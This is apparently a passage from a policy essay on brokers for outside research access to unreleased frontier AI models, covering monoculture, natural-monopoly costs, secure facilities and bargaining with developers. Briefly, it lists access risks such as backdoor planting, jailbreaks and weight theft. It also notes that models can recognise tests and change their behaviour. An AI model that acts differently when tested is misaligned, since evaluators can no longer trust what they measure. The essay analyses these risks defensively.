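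Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are more concerned with the people whom a shared decision-maker misjudges. They argue that a single arbitrary refusal usually wrongs nobody, with exceptions such as racial discrimination and broken promises. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. If every employer adopts the same rule, though, some people lose access to a whole area of life. A harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

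The first half of this argument fits access brokers less well than employers, because a broker that exists to serve the public arguably owes applicants good reasons even if there are ten other brokers. The second half fits better, though losing access to frontier models is less serious for most people than being unable to find work. A sole broker has to justify its refusals more fully than one of several would, because an applicant it refuses has nowhere else to apply.

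Creel and Hellman argue that breaking up a monopoly might not be enough, because separate algorithms trained on the same data can exclude the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation of firms that screen job applicants with language models. Somewhat more applicants failed to get any interview when all the firms used models from one company than when they chose models at random. The increase was much larger when every firm used the same model. Brokers with similar but separate reviewers may therefore keep much of the benefit of having more than one broker.

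Creel and Hellman's remedy is to keep several judges of roughly equal quality and pick one at random for each decision. One broker could do this with several panels. A first application would have the same chance of approval as before, but a team that applied again the next year would probably face different people. The same would be true of a dangerous team, a risk that hardly arises in the hiring and lending cases Creel and Hellman had in mind.

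### Vetting has a threshold, rationing has fixed places

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply to both of these arguments. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 proof, so he is partly reconsidering his own criticism. Their main point about exclusion is that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Using many algorithms changes who those ten are, but it reduces their number only if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. In that case, the critics have assumed, without saying so, that there are more jobs.

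This seems right for hiring, but an access broker does both kinds of selection, vetting and rationing. Vetting can approve every project that is safe enough, so a second broker can correct a wrong refusal without anyone else losing out. Rationing fills a fixed number of places. If ten teams pass vetting and there is room for two, eight go without, however many brokers there are. The worry about exclusion therefore applies mainly to vetting, while Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to rationing.

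Hedden and Raghavan also argue that combining several judges into one can work at least as well as keeping them separate, and often better. They doubt that this is practical in hiring, where rival firms would have to pool their algorithms. A broker could do it more easily by appointing a panel.

### A mistaken blacklist

Suppose a database wrongly lists the leader of the university team as an employee of a rival developer, and all three brokers in a country refuse anyone on the list. All three are then certain to refuse the team, whereas a sound project has about a 3% chance of three refusals if the gates are independent, like those in the illustration.

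*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measures something similar in 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics reused their results for any further application within 330 days. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, which is more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

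Some of those people may have been weaker candidates, whom separate judges would also have turned down. The researchers compared their data with an earlier experiment in which fictitious applications were sent to 108 large US companies and rejections looked independent. But those applications were written to be about equally appealing, so the experiment could hardly have shown companies agreeing about merit. The study is good evidence that outcomes cluster when one company does the screening, but weaker evidence about how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

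The simulation also shows how a blacklist differs from a shared supplier. Bommasani and colleagues had 495 pymetrics models score a random sample of applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. The models used the same games but weighed the results differently, whereas a blacklist gives decision-makers no results to weigh.

Brokers could limit the damage by sharing facts but not verdicts. The team leader can check and dispute a fact such as "employed by a rival developer until 2024", and different brokers can reasonably treat it differently. An entry that says only "refused" allows neither. Creel and Hellman give a similar example from lending, in which a lender that has to explain a refusal gives the borrower a chance to correct a false record of bankruptcy. A single broker has one advantage here because it has only one record to correct, while several brokers that copied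 the database would each have to fix their own copy.

### A second application next door

A team whose project really is dangerous could be refused by one broker and apply to another without mentioning the refusal. In the illustration, its chance of getting in rises from 5% with one broker to about 14% with three. The real figure could be higher. A dishonest team can use a refusal letter to work out what to hide, just as a sound team can use one to improve its safety plan, and a team that can choose where to apply will look for the most lenient broker. The first broker may also have refused because of something the second doesn't know, such as a leak from the applicant's previous laboratory.

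An earlier refusal is evidence that a project is dangerous. The single gate in the illustration turns away 24 sound projects and 19 dangerous ones. Dangerous projects make up 20% of the original applications, 44% of those the gate refuses, and 71% of those refused a second time. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, a broker should require more approvals for a project that another broker has already refused. It can do that only if it knows about the refusal, so keeping every broker's records secret from the others would also be a mistake.

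Brokers could admit a new project on one approval, but admit a project that someone has already refused only if two further reviews both favour it. With the illustration's numbers, this admits 68 sound projects and 1.05 dangerous ones, against 56 and 1 for the single gate. That is about 12 more sound projects per round and one more dangerous project every 20 or so rounds. It takes about 161 reviews. Two other brokers could hear the appeal, or one broker could give it to two reviewers who had no part in the original decision. The new reviewers should see the evidence behind the refusal, including anything the applicant left out, but if they simply defer to the first verdict, the appeal will admit no additional projects.

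## Does secure access cost less under one roof?

The appeal process in the last example took about 161 reviews instead of 100, but reviewing proposals probably costs a broker less than providing secure access. Once approved, the university team needs a secure place to extract activations from an unreleased model, and three brokers might each have to build one. The economic case for a single broker is that such a facility costs too much to pay for three times.

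### When one provider is cheaper than several

Economists call an activity a natural monopoly if one provider can do all of it more cheaply than any group of providers that divides it up. William Baumol formalised the idea in 1977 with two fellow economists, Bailey and Willig. The economist Eli Noam quotes their definition, an industry in which "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, writes the condition as

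C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

where C is the cost of producing a given amount, Q is the total amount, and the q's are any way of dividing Q among k providers. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive.

Economies of scale, which mean that average cost falls as output grows, are slightly different from natural monopoly. For a provider of one service, average costs that fall all the way up to output Q guarantee a natural monopoly at Q, but a natural monopoly can exist without them. In one of Joskow's examples, producing q costs 1 + q², so the average cost falls until q reaches 1 and then rises. Two equal providers would spend a total of 2 + Q²/2, which is more than a single provider's 1 + Q² until Q reaches about 1.41. Between 1 and 1.41, the single provider's average cost is rising, but it still spends less than two providers would. Similarly, a central broker that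 had grown slightly past its most efficient size could still cost less than two brokers.

Putting several services under one provider saves money only if there are economies of scope, meaning that providing them together costs less than providing them separately. Economies of scale alone aren't enough. Joskow gives the cost function q₁ + q₂ + (q₁q₂)^(1/3). Doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost, but two providers that each offered one service would avoid the last term. A broker that hosts both biology experiments and interpretability work might have costs like these if the two kinds of project needed different security rules and interfered with each other.

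### What the money buys

A broker that offers deep access needs a room or an enclave that lets results out but keeps weights in, computers that can run the model, screened staff, lawyers, and people to read the logs. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list safeguards that other industries use with visiting auditors, including accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, document rooms, and escorts. They warn that developers may lack staff with the knowledge or time to run such safeguards.

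The fullest account of what all this protects against comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They sort the risks of outside access into seven categories:

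- model theft, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about the training to build something similar
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, where an attacker uses a visitor's stolen login
- access persistence, where a visitor's access still works after the project ends

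Their access–risk matrix rates each kind of access low, medium or high for each risk and for weaponisation, the harm that might follow. The university team first needs read-only access to a model's internals, which rates high for theft and accidental exposure. If the team also wants to change activations, it needs write access, which rates high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence. A facility built for the first experiment might therefore need different protections for the second. The read-only rating covers weights as well as activations, so the risk of theft should be lower at a facility that released only activations. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats behind them remain hypothetical.

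The cost of protection depends heavily on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant for cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for an organisation that is a nation state's priority target. Developers' current best practice doesn't reach level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of a standard for that level. The American think tank IFP says that reaching it takes work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains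 would take years.

Research also makes a secure site harder to run. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that organisations could build today, with one-way data links and strict partitions between systems. Its security depends partly on limited connections, restricted physical access and fixed software, but the university team and the next team would each bring new code.

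Hurel and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any of the controls they recommend. The billion-dollar budgets for Anthropic's partnership with Accenture include the testing itself, so they don't show what it would cost to host other people's research. The comparison below therefore uses invented numbers.

### One broker's budget and three brokers' budgets

Suppose a broker has fixed costs of $12 million a year: $10 million for the secure facility and $2 million for an office that vets applicants, negotiates contracts and chooses projects. Each project adds $200,000 for staff time and computing. With 60 projects a year, one broker spends $24 million, or $400,000 per project. If three brokers split the same 60 projects and each has its own facility and office, together they spend $48 million, or $800,000 per project.

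Three brokers would cost $24 million more than one however many projects there are, because the difference is two extra sets of fixed costs. With 600 projects, one broker would spend $132 million and three would spend $156 million, a difference of $40,000 per project. This is still a natural monopoly by the formal definition, but $40,000 per project is much easier to accept in return for a second opinion or a spare facility.

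A single facility might not have room for 600 projects, though. If it could hold only 200, even a sole broker would need three facilities and spend $152 million. Being a single organisation would then save it only $4 million.

| Arrangement | 60 projects | 600 projects in one facility | 600 projects in three facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broker | $24m | $132m | $152m |
| Three brokers, one facility each | $48m | $156m | $156m |
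| Three brokers sharing the facilities | $28m | $136m | $156m |

The case for a single site is therefore strongest while the field is small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Research access could outgrow a single site sooner than testing does, because there are far more researchers than developers.

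### Three copies or one rich target

Extra sites can also mean extra chances of theft. Suppose three brokers each hold a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all three copies stay safe that year is 0.98³, or about 94.1%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 5.9%. If all three brokers ran the same software, one flaw might expose all three copies at once, and the combined risk would be closer to 2%.

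The 2% is also invented. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But in February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the weights soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use this case as their example of accidental exposure. It shows that vetting achieves little if every approved researcher receives a copy.

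Using one central site would mean fewer copies of the models to protect, but the site would attract more capable thieves. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, so the warning deserves some weight, although the article gives no estimate of the risk.

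This objection is a reason to divide the models among three brokers, but not to give each broker every developer's models, because each would then attract spies as much as the central site. If each of three sites held a third of the models, the chance of at least one theft would still be 5.9%, but any particular model would face a 2% risk, and one break-in couldn't take them all. A central site would be safer for the average model only if its own risk stayed below 2%. Spending three security budgets on one building might achieve that. With no public record of thefts, it's hard to say whether the better defences would outweigh the extra attention from spies.

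An attacker may be able to get in from outside the building with stolen credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of data from those databases. A central broker whose staff had logins at every developer would create a similar weakness, even if it held no model weights.

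Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A later RAND report extends the security levels to this kind of knowledge, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A broker that works with every developer has more opportunities to spread it than one that works with two. Keeping separate staff for each developer to limit this risk would use up some of the savings from having one organisation.

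### What is expensive to duplicate?

In the invented budget, most of the fixed cost is for the facility. If that is right, three brokers could share one facility and spend $28 million on 60 projects, avoiding $20 million of the $24 million that separate facilities would add. Each broker would still decide independently whom to admit. If the proportions were reversed, with $2 million for the facility and $10 million for the office, sharing would save only $4 million.

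Duplicating the vetting seems to cost less than duplicating the secure building, because most of the vetting work grows with the number of applications. Three brokers that each read a third of the proposals do about as much reading as one broker that reads them all. The cost rises when refused teams apply to another broker. The brokers can avoid repeating background checks if they accept each other's results.

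A shortage of skilled reviewers may limit brokers more than a shortage of money. Nguyen and colleagues think a testing body's scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, many of whom already work for private companies. Brokers would want some of the same people to judge proposals. Three brokers might bid up reviewers' salaries or settle for weaker reviewers, and a budget that assumes a fixed cost per project leaves out both effects.

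Legal work grows with the number of brokers. One broker that deals with five developers needs five agreements, while three brokers that each deal with all five need fifteen. Each developer also has to inspect three organisations' security and answer three sets of questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations. A standard contract could remove much of this duplication without merging the brokers.

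Choosing projects is probably the cheapest job to duplicate, since it mostly takes a panel and some meetings. It is also where an applicant gains most from a second opinion, so the expense of a secure building is a poor reason to have only one panel.

Remote access may make secure buildings less important. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some grey-box and white-box methods remotely, without direct access to the weights. Hurel and colleagues already assign every technical control in their list to the developer. If the model stays on the developer's machines, the brokers don't have to build secure sites or hold copies. In the invented example, cutting each broker's facility cost from $10 million to $1 million would reduce the cost gap between one broker and three from $24 million to $6 million. Some of the expense would move to the developer, which would have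 to build and maintain the interface, but one interface could serve all the brokers.

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check a claim about a computation without seeing the secret data behind it, could protect both sides further. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that these tools probably still needed to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Enclaves, for example, required all parties to be online at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that enclave-type protection may not be enough for the most sensitive national security settings, and proposes stronger hardware protection for model weights.

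Remote access also has to go deeper than it used to. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that experts at a meeting in May 2026 no longer considered a question-and-answer interface adequate for advanced models, partly because models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. The experts wanted access to raw chains of thought and internal representations. Each addition gives an attacker more information. For example, researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its architecture. For now, projects that need to alter a model or handle its weights probably still require an expensive site, while many others don't.

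### Bidding to be the only provider

A sole provider may lose its savings to inefficiency. Joskow describes how managers without competitors can let costs rise, and how a monopoly may spend money protecting its position. A monopoly's effect on quality is harder to predict, since it can provide too much quality or too little. A grant-funded broker might never overcharge anyone, but it could take nine months to answer an application.

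In the invented example with 60 projects, the sole broker's costs would have to double before three brokers with separate facilities became cheaper. With 600 projects in one facility, an 18% rise would be enough. Waste by a sole broker is therefore a weak reason to split up a small, expensive service, but a much stronger reason to split up a large one.

In 1968, the American economist Harold Demsetz proposed that companies that can't sensibly compete side by side can still compete for the right to be the only provider. A government could invite bids to run the access broker for five years, choose the best offer, and reopen bidding when the term ended. With enough independent bidders, the winner can't charge much more than its costs.

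Joskow thinks this suits services such as rubbish collection and ambulances, where the buyer can define the job easily and a losing company can take its vehicles elsewhere. Much of the cost of a secure research facility, by contrast, is sunk, so the owner couldn't recover it by using the building for something else. Near the end of its term, the operator would have little reason to invest in equipment that might help its successor. It would also know far more about the real costs than any challenger. The economist Oliver Williamson raised similar objections against Demsetz in 1976.

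American cities tried franchises for gas, electricity and telephones in the late nineteenth century. Many of the long contracts broke down because they had no workable way to adjust prices and services as conditions changed, and corruption made matters worse. New York and Wisconsin turned to state commissions in 1907, and by 1920 more than two-thirds of the states had them. Local cable television franchises, however, seem to have avoided the serious problems Williamson predicted. Research access looks more like the franchises that failed. A five-year contract signed in December 2021 would have predated ChatGPT, and the parties could hardly have specified what researchers would need by the time it ended.

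The lowest bid could be the most dangerous, because a bidder can save money by spending less on guards or reviewers. A government could reduce the problem of sunk costs by owning the building and inviting bids only for its operation. It would still need someone to monitor the operator and renegotiate the terms, which is close to having a regulator.

### One facility, several deciders

Another remedy would be for one secure facility to host whatever projects several independent brokers approve, much as a network of secure data centres in the United States hosts research on federal statistics. Many countries have similarly split power lines and power stations between different companies. Running two sets of power lines down the same street makes little sense, but many power stations can compete to supply electricity through one set. A company that owns both extends its monopoly over the lines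 to the power stations, where no monopoly is needed.

The split works only if the host treats the brokers fairly. Joskow explains that a network owner that also competes with its customers has an incentive to disadvantage them. A facility with its own vetting panel could make other brokers' projects wait longest, so the host probably shouldn't choose projects. It would still need the power to refuse code that threatened its security, but someone else should be able to check those refusals. It would also need a rule for dividing places among the brokers. Sharing one building also means that everyone's work would stop if it closed.

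Setting the price of access is also difficult. If the host charged each project only the $200,000 it adds to costs, the fees would not cover the $10 million facility. Spreading that sum over 60 projects would add about $167,000 to each bill, which could exclude most university teams. But a price set too low can weaken the owner's incentive to invest. Joskow argues that this happened after a 1996 law opened American local telephone networks to competitors, and the regulator made the existing companies lease out parts of their networks at its estimate of their cost. A direct subsidy could avoid some of these problems for a shared research facility, but someone would have to keep paying it.

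Nguyen and colleagues propose a related separation, splitting the testing body that Hassabis wants into three functions with different funding. Neutral funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for testing infrastructure that every evaluator could use, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For example, RAND could work with the Center for Democracy and Technology to coordinate evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

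Nguyen and colleagues proposed their plan mainly for independence, not cost, and the infrastructure they have in mind is mostly common testing tools. The plan would still suit a secure research facility, because industry could pay for the most expensive part without choosing who uses it. But developers could fund a building and then decline to put any models in it. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore tie multiyear funding to model access in the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either one. That access would include models the company uses only internally.

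## Bargaining with developers as one buyer

Nobody can study an unreleased model until its developer agrees to terms, and a central broker might get better terms than several could. Developers want some things that only outsiders can supply, such as believable evidence that a model is safe. If there are several brokers, a developer that dislikes one broker's demands can go to another, so it has little reason to concede much. A developer facing a single broker has to reach a deal or go without.

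### Who can afford to walk away

Economists often analyse talks like these with a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Schmal (2023), in *Downstream Profit Effects of Horizontal Mergers*, sets out the version used here. Suppose an agreement is worth V points in total, counting everything both sides care about. If the talks fail, the developer still has an outside option worth d, and the researchers have one worth r. Nash's solution gives the developer the share x that maximises the two sides' gains multiplied together:

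(x − d)(V − x − r)

If the two sides have equal bargaining strength, each gets the value of its outside option plus half of what remains, so x = d + (V − d − r)/2. The table applies this formula to an agreement worth 100 points, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Developer's outside option | Researchers' outside option | Developer gets | Researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One broker, and both sides need a deal | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
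| A second broker would leave the developer 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| One broker, and researchers can use public models instead | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| One broker, but the developer can do without outsiders | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The first broker's researchers lose 30 points because a second broker exists, even if the developer never goes to the second one. In practice, they might have to accept a wider redaction clause or a shorter visit.

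In the last row, having a single broker achieves very little. A developer that refuses everyone keeps its secrets, saves its engineers' time and loses no sales. If refusing is worth 80 points to the developer, a second broker's offer of 60 makes no difference, because the developer still does better by refusing.

How much a developer loses by refusing access depends on whom it refuses. After the promises of embedded evaluation and the White House accord, a company that turned away every evaluator would have to explain why. It could still turn away every academic who wanted to study activations, because neither the promises nor the accord covers them.

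Developers may also be able to get outside testing without a broker. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies came close to testing each other's models. If a rival's approval could satisfy customers or regulators, each company would have less need of independent researchers.

### When separate brokers do better

The argument also assumes that the brokers offer roughly the same thing. Horn and Wolinsky's *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988) models a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to form one union or two. In the model, the workers form one union if the groups can replace each other and two if the firm needs both.

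A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a developer wants outsiders to check its model for biological risks and for deception, and a specialist broker handles each. The two checks together are worth 100 points to the developer, but one alone is worth only 20, because it won't reassure a customer who worries about both problems. If the brokers merge, they split the 100 points evenly with the developer and get 50. If they bargain separately, each can point out that the developer would drop from 100 points to 20 without its check. Each broker then splits those 80 points evenly with the developer and gets 40, so the two brokers get 80 in total.

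Now suppose the brokers are rivals offering much the same check, so that one alone is worth 80 points. Each adds only 20 points to what the other offers and gets half of that, or 10. The two brokers get 20 in total, whereas a merged broker would get 50. In this example, separate brokers get more than a merged one whenever one alone is worth less than half as much as both.

Specialists can also ask for too much. In the first case they leave the developer with 20 points, so a developer that valued its privacy at 30 would refuse both. A merged broker would offer it a deal worth accepting.

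Even rivals don't always gain by merging. *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) studied competing firms that bargain with their suppliers. In one of Schmal's worked cases, two shops sell identical goods and buy them from the same supplier. When the shops merge, the price they pay rises from 1/6 to 1/4 and their total profit falls by about 9%. A separate shop loses customers to its rival when it pays more, so it resists a high price harder than a merged one does. A 1996 model by von Ungern-Sternberg gives the opposite result, partly because it assumes something different about how much the shops sell after bargaining. Brokers don't compete for shoppers, so neither model fits them well. Still, a broker that could lose researchers to a rival might bargain harder than the only broker would.

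### What libraries paid publishers

University libraries have bargained with journal publishers for decades. Each publisher is the only seller of its own journals, much as each developer controls access to its own models. A library that bargains alone has little influence on general prices. *Librarians and the terrible fix* (Bergstrom, 2010) pointed out that one university can't expect a publisher to change its pricing by cancelling while the others keep paying. Some libraries did save money by bargaining hard, and Stanford and Caltech saved more by buying only the most cost-effective individual journals.

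For a long time, libraries couldn't find out what other libraries paid, because the large commercial publishers insisted on confidentiality clauses. Bergstrom and several colleagues got around the clauses by requesting contracts under state open-records laws. Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, sued Washington State University to keep its contract secret and lost, as Bergstrom (2014) recounts in *Secrets of the big deal journal pricing*. According to Library Journal's *Study*, the requests produced more than 360 contracts from 55 university libraries and a dozen consortia (groups of libraries that buy together).

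*Evaluating big deal journal bundles* (Bergstrom, Courant and McAfee, 2014) reports that the University of Michigan paid $2.16 million for Elsevier's main bundle, while the University of Wisconsin, only about a tenth smaller, paid $1.22 million. Bergstrom attributes much of the variation between universities to what each had spent on paper journals in the late 1990s. Publishers had used that spending to estimate how much a library would pay, typically adding 10–15% and then raising the price by 7% a year. Some of the remaining difference came from how well each university bargained.

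The same list allows a rough comparison between universities that bought jointly and those that bought alone. Price divided by enrolment was about $22 per student for Arizona's public universities, $32 for three Illinois campuses and $40 for the University of California (UC), all of which had joint licences. The median for the 20 large research universities that bought alone was about $50. But the University of Tennessee, one of those 20, paid only $21, and Wisconsin and the University of Texas at Austin paid less per student than UC did. Size may have helped buyers as much as joint purchasing.

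Secrecy about access terms is easier to fix than weak bargaining power. A central broker would know what every developer had agreed to, so no developer could convince it that a reasonable request was unheard of. Several brokers could share this knowledge if they published their terms, as Transluce did for its work at OpenAI.

### Three attempts to bargain together

UC's ten campuses were paying Elsevier about $10 million a year by 2018, according to an Inside Higher Ed report quoted in AVNetwork's *Elsevier ends journal access for UC system*. The university wanted to spend less, keep full reading access and make all its authors' articles free for anyone to read. Library Journal's *University of California, Elsevier Reach Transformative OA Agreement* reports that Elsevier's terms would have added sizeable publishing fees to a subscription bill that rose every year. Elsevier says in CalMatters'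 *UC vs Elsevier* that it offered to limit subscription increases to inflation and to fund a fivefold increase in open access publishing.

The contract expired at the start of 2019, and Elsevier cut off new articles that July. When the two sides settled in March 2021, UC regained its reading access, including some journals it hadn't subscribed to before, and its authors could make articles free to read in most of Elsevier's journals. According to the University of California's *Elsevier OA agreement*, Elsevier takes 15% off the publishing fee in most journals, and UC's libraries pay the first $1,000, or the whole fee for authors without grants. UC says this costs less than continuing its subscriptions would have. The agreement now runs until the end of 2027. UC got most of what it wanted, but its researchers went about 21 months without a subscription to new articles.

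Germany's main research organisations set up Projekt DEAL in 2014 to negotiate for the whole country with the three largest publishers. *No Deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2021) describes how Wiley agreed in January 2019 to give full reading access and make German authors' articles free to read, for €2,750 per published article. Springer Nature accepted the same fee a year later, but Elsevier did not. About 70 institutions had let their Elsevier contracts lapse at the end of 2016, and about 110 more did so a year later. After talks collapsed in July 2018, Elsevier cut off access to new issues, and more than 200 institutions were eventually without a contract. The two sides did not reach an agreement until 2023.

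DEAL therefore got two publishers to agree to a common price, while the third held out for years. Bergstrom notes that bargaining often fails when neither side knows how much the other values a deal. A central broker would face the same problem with developers, and one failed negotiation would shut out every researcher who depended on the broker.

Jisc, which negotiates for British universities, bargained with Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage at the same time. UKSG's *Jisc secures landmark publishing agreements for UK universities* (2025) reported in December that Jisc had concluded talks with all five. The agreements cover more than 11,000 journals, and some drop the usual link between the price and the number of articles a university publishes. Jisc said the agreements saved money compared with past prices, but its announcement didn't say how much. Elsevier announced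 its three-year agreement the following February in *Elsevier and Jisc agree three-year read and publish agreement for UK institutions* (2026).

Jisc said the simultaneous talks created "healthy competitive pressure", according to Times Higher Education's *UK universities strike deal with four major publishers*. But each university decides whether to accept the deals Jisc negotiates, and several turned down the Elsevier agreement. UKSG's *Three major research universities opt out of new "big publisher" deals* quotes the University of Kent as saying it would put the money into open access publishing instead.

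Access brokers could copy this federated arrangement. A shared negotiator would agree on terms with every developer, and each broker would decide whether to accept them and which researchers to admit. Because brokers could refuse the terms, the negotiator couldn't threaten to withdraw all the brokers together. Negotiating with all the developers at once would also help, because a broker that already had access to four companies' models could more easily reject a bad offer from the fifth.

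Economists disagree about how much library consortia gain. Jeon and Menicucci (2015), in *The Benefits of Diverse Preferences in Library Consortia*, cite an earlier estimate that even the largest consortium bought only 2 or 3% of the world's journals by value, while the largest publisher had more than 20% of sales. Readers also can't replace one journal with another. In Jeon and Menicucci's own model, which leaves out any gain in buying power, a consortium helps when its members want different journals. If one library spends its whole budget with publisher A and another with publisher B, pooling the budgets makes the publishers compete for both. Libraries with similar tastes gain nothing or lose.

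Most of this is about money, which is rarely what stops a developer from granting access. But the point about size still applies, because a national broker might represent every researcher in its country and still account for only a small part of what a developer cares about.

### What readers did without access

UC and DEAL could hold out partly because their researchers still had articles to read. UC kept access to Elsevier's articles from before 2019, and librarians and researchers told UCLA's student newspaper that the break with Elsevier had mattered less than they expected (Hwang, 2020).

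A UC poll of about 7,300 people is less reassuring. UC Davis Library's *Elsevier 2020 impact poll summary* (2022) reports that 33% of respondents felt a significant impact, rising to 52% in the health sciences, and another 44% overall felt some impact. To get articles, 37% asked a colleague at another institution, 27% found copies online, 14% used interlibrary loan and 11% asked the author. More than a quarter said they didn't try to get an article by any method. The library stresses that the poll wasn't a scientific survey. Synapse's *UCSF scientists defy Elsevier's embargo* (2020) reports that nearly half of the respondents to another survey, at UC San Francisco, said they used illicit websites such as Sci-Hub.

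Fraser and colleagues studied about 410,000 articles from the affected German institutions to see what researchers cited and where they published. The share of citations going to Elsevier journals fell by only 0.4 percentage points in 2019 and 0.6 in 2020, so most researchers evidently found ways to read what they needed. Elsevier's share of the articles those institutions published fell more, from 25.3% in 2015 to 20.6% in 2020. This decline began before the cut-off, but the largest yearly drops came after it. By refusing a deal, Elsevier may have lost some authors as well as subscription income.

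Researchers cut off from a closed model have poorer substitutes than readers cut off from a journal. They can use models with public weights, but the best of those trail the leading closed models by some months. If the closed model has been released, they can use its public interface, but that doesn't give them access to its activations. The nearest thing to interlibrary loan would be asking an embedded evaluator to run the experiment, if the evaluator had time and its contract allowed it. The equivalent of using Sci-Hub would be using stolen weights, and the theft of those weights would be a security disaster.

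A borrowed copy of an article also has the same content as the original, but a result from a public model may not hold for a different model. The university team is asking about one particular unreleased model, and work on other models can't answer its question.

Meanwhile, a developer that refuses the team gives up no subscription income and probably few of the other benefits of outside research. The outside options therefore favour the developer much more than they favoured Elsevier. A single broker would stop developers from playing brokers off against each other, but developers would still lose little by refusing.

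### The mice that DuPont controlled

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bargained over access to research material, a closer comparison than journals. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two important techniques for engineering mice. One produced the OncoMouse, which has an added gene that makes it prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets scientists remove a gene in a chosen tissue or at a chosen time. DuPont restricted how academics could share the mice and sought rights over inventions that came from using them.

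The NIH reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998 and the OncoMouse in 1999 that let academic scientists use and share the mice for non-commercial research on much easier terms. The NIH funds much of American biomedical research, so it could negotiate for far more scientists than any single university could. The concession probably cost DuPont little, because it kept its right to charge companies, where most of the money was likely to be.

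Murray, Aghion and colleagues tested the effect in *Of Mice and Academics* (2009). They looked at papers that had each introduced a new kind of mouse, and compared the change in citations to papers on mice covered by the agreements with the change for the other papers over the same years. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all mouse research equally. Citations to papers on the covered mice rose significantly relative to the rest. Much of the increase came from scientists and institutions new to those mice and from work in new directions, which matters for whether restricted access narrows research agendas.

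The study is good evidence that easier terms can broaden research, but a citation doesn't prove that anyone used the mouse. Only two techniques became easier to use, so something else that made them popular around 1998 could account for part of the rise. Some researchers may also have switched from other mice to the covered ones, which would exaggerate the difference. Finally, the comparison measures the effect of better terms, so it can't show that several funders bargaining separately would have got worse ones.

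The NIH also had an easier job than an access broker would. Sharing a mouse with another laboratory didn't put the patent at risk, because DuPont could still enforce it in court. A developer can't recover leaked weights, and it may worry that even a careful visitor will remember something useful to a rival.

### The dispute over publication

That worry came up in the negotiations between developers and evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reports that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

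The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers a trade secret can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks, which leads to arguments over redactions.

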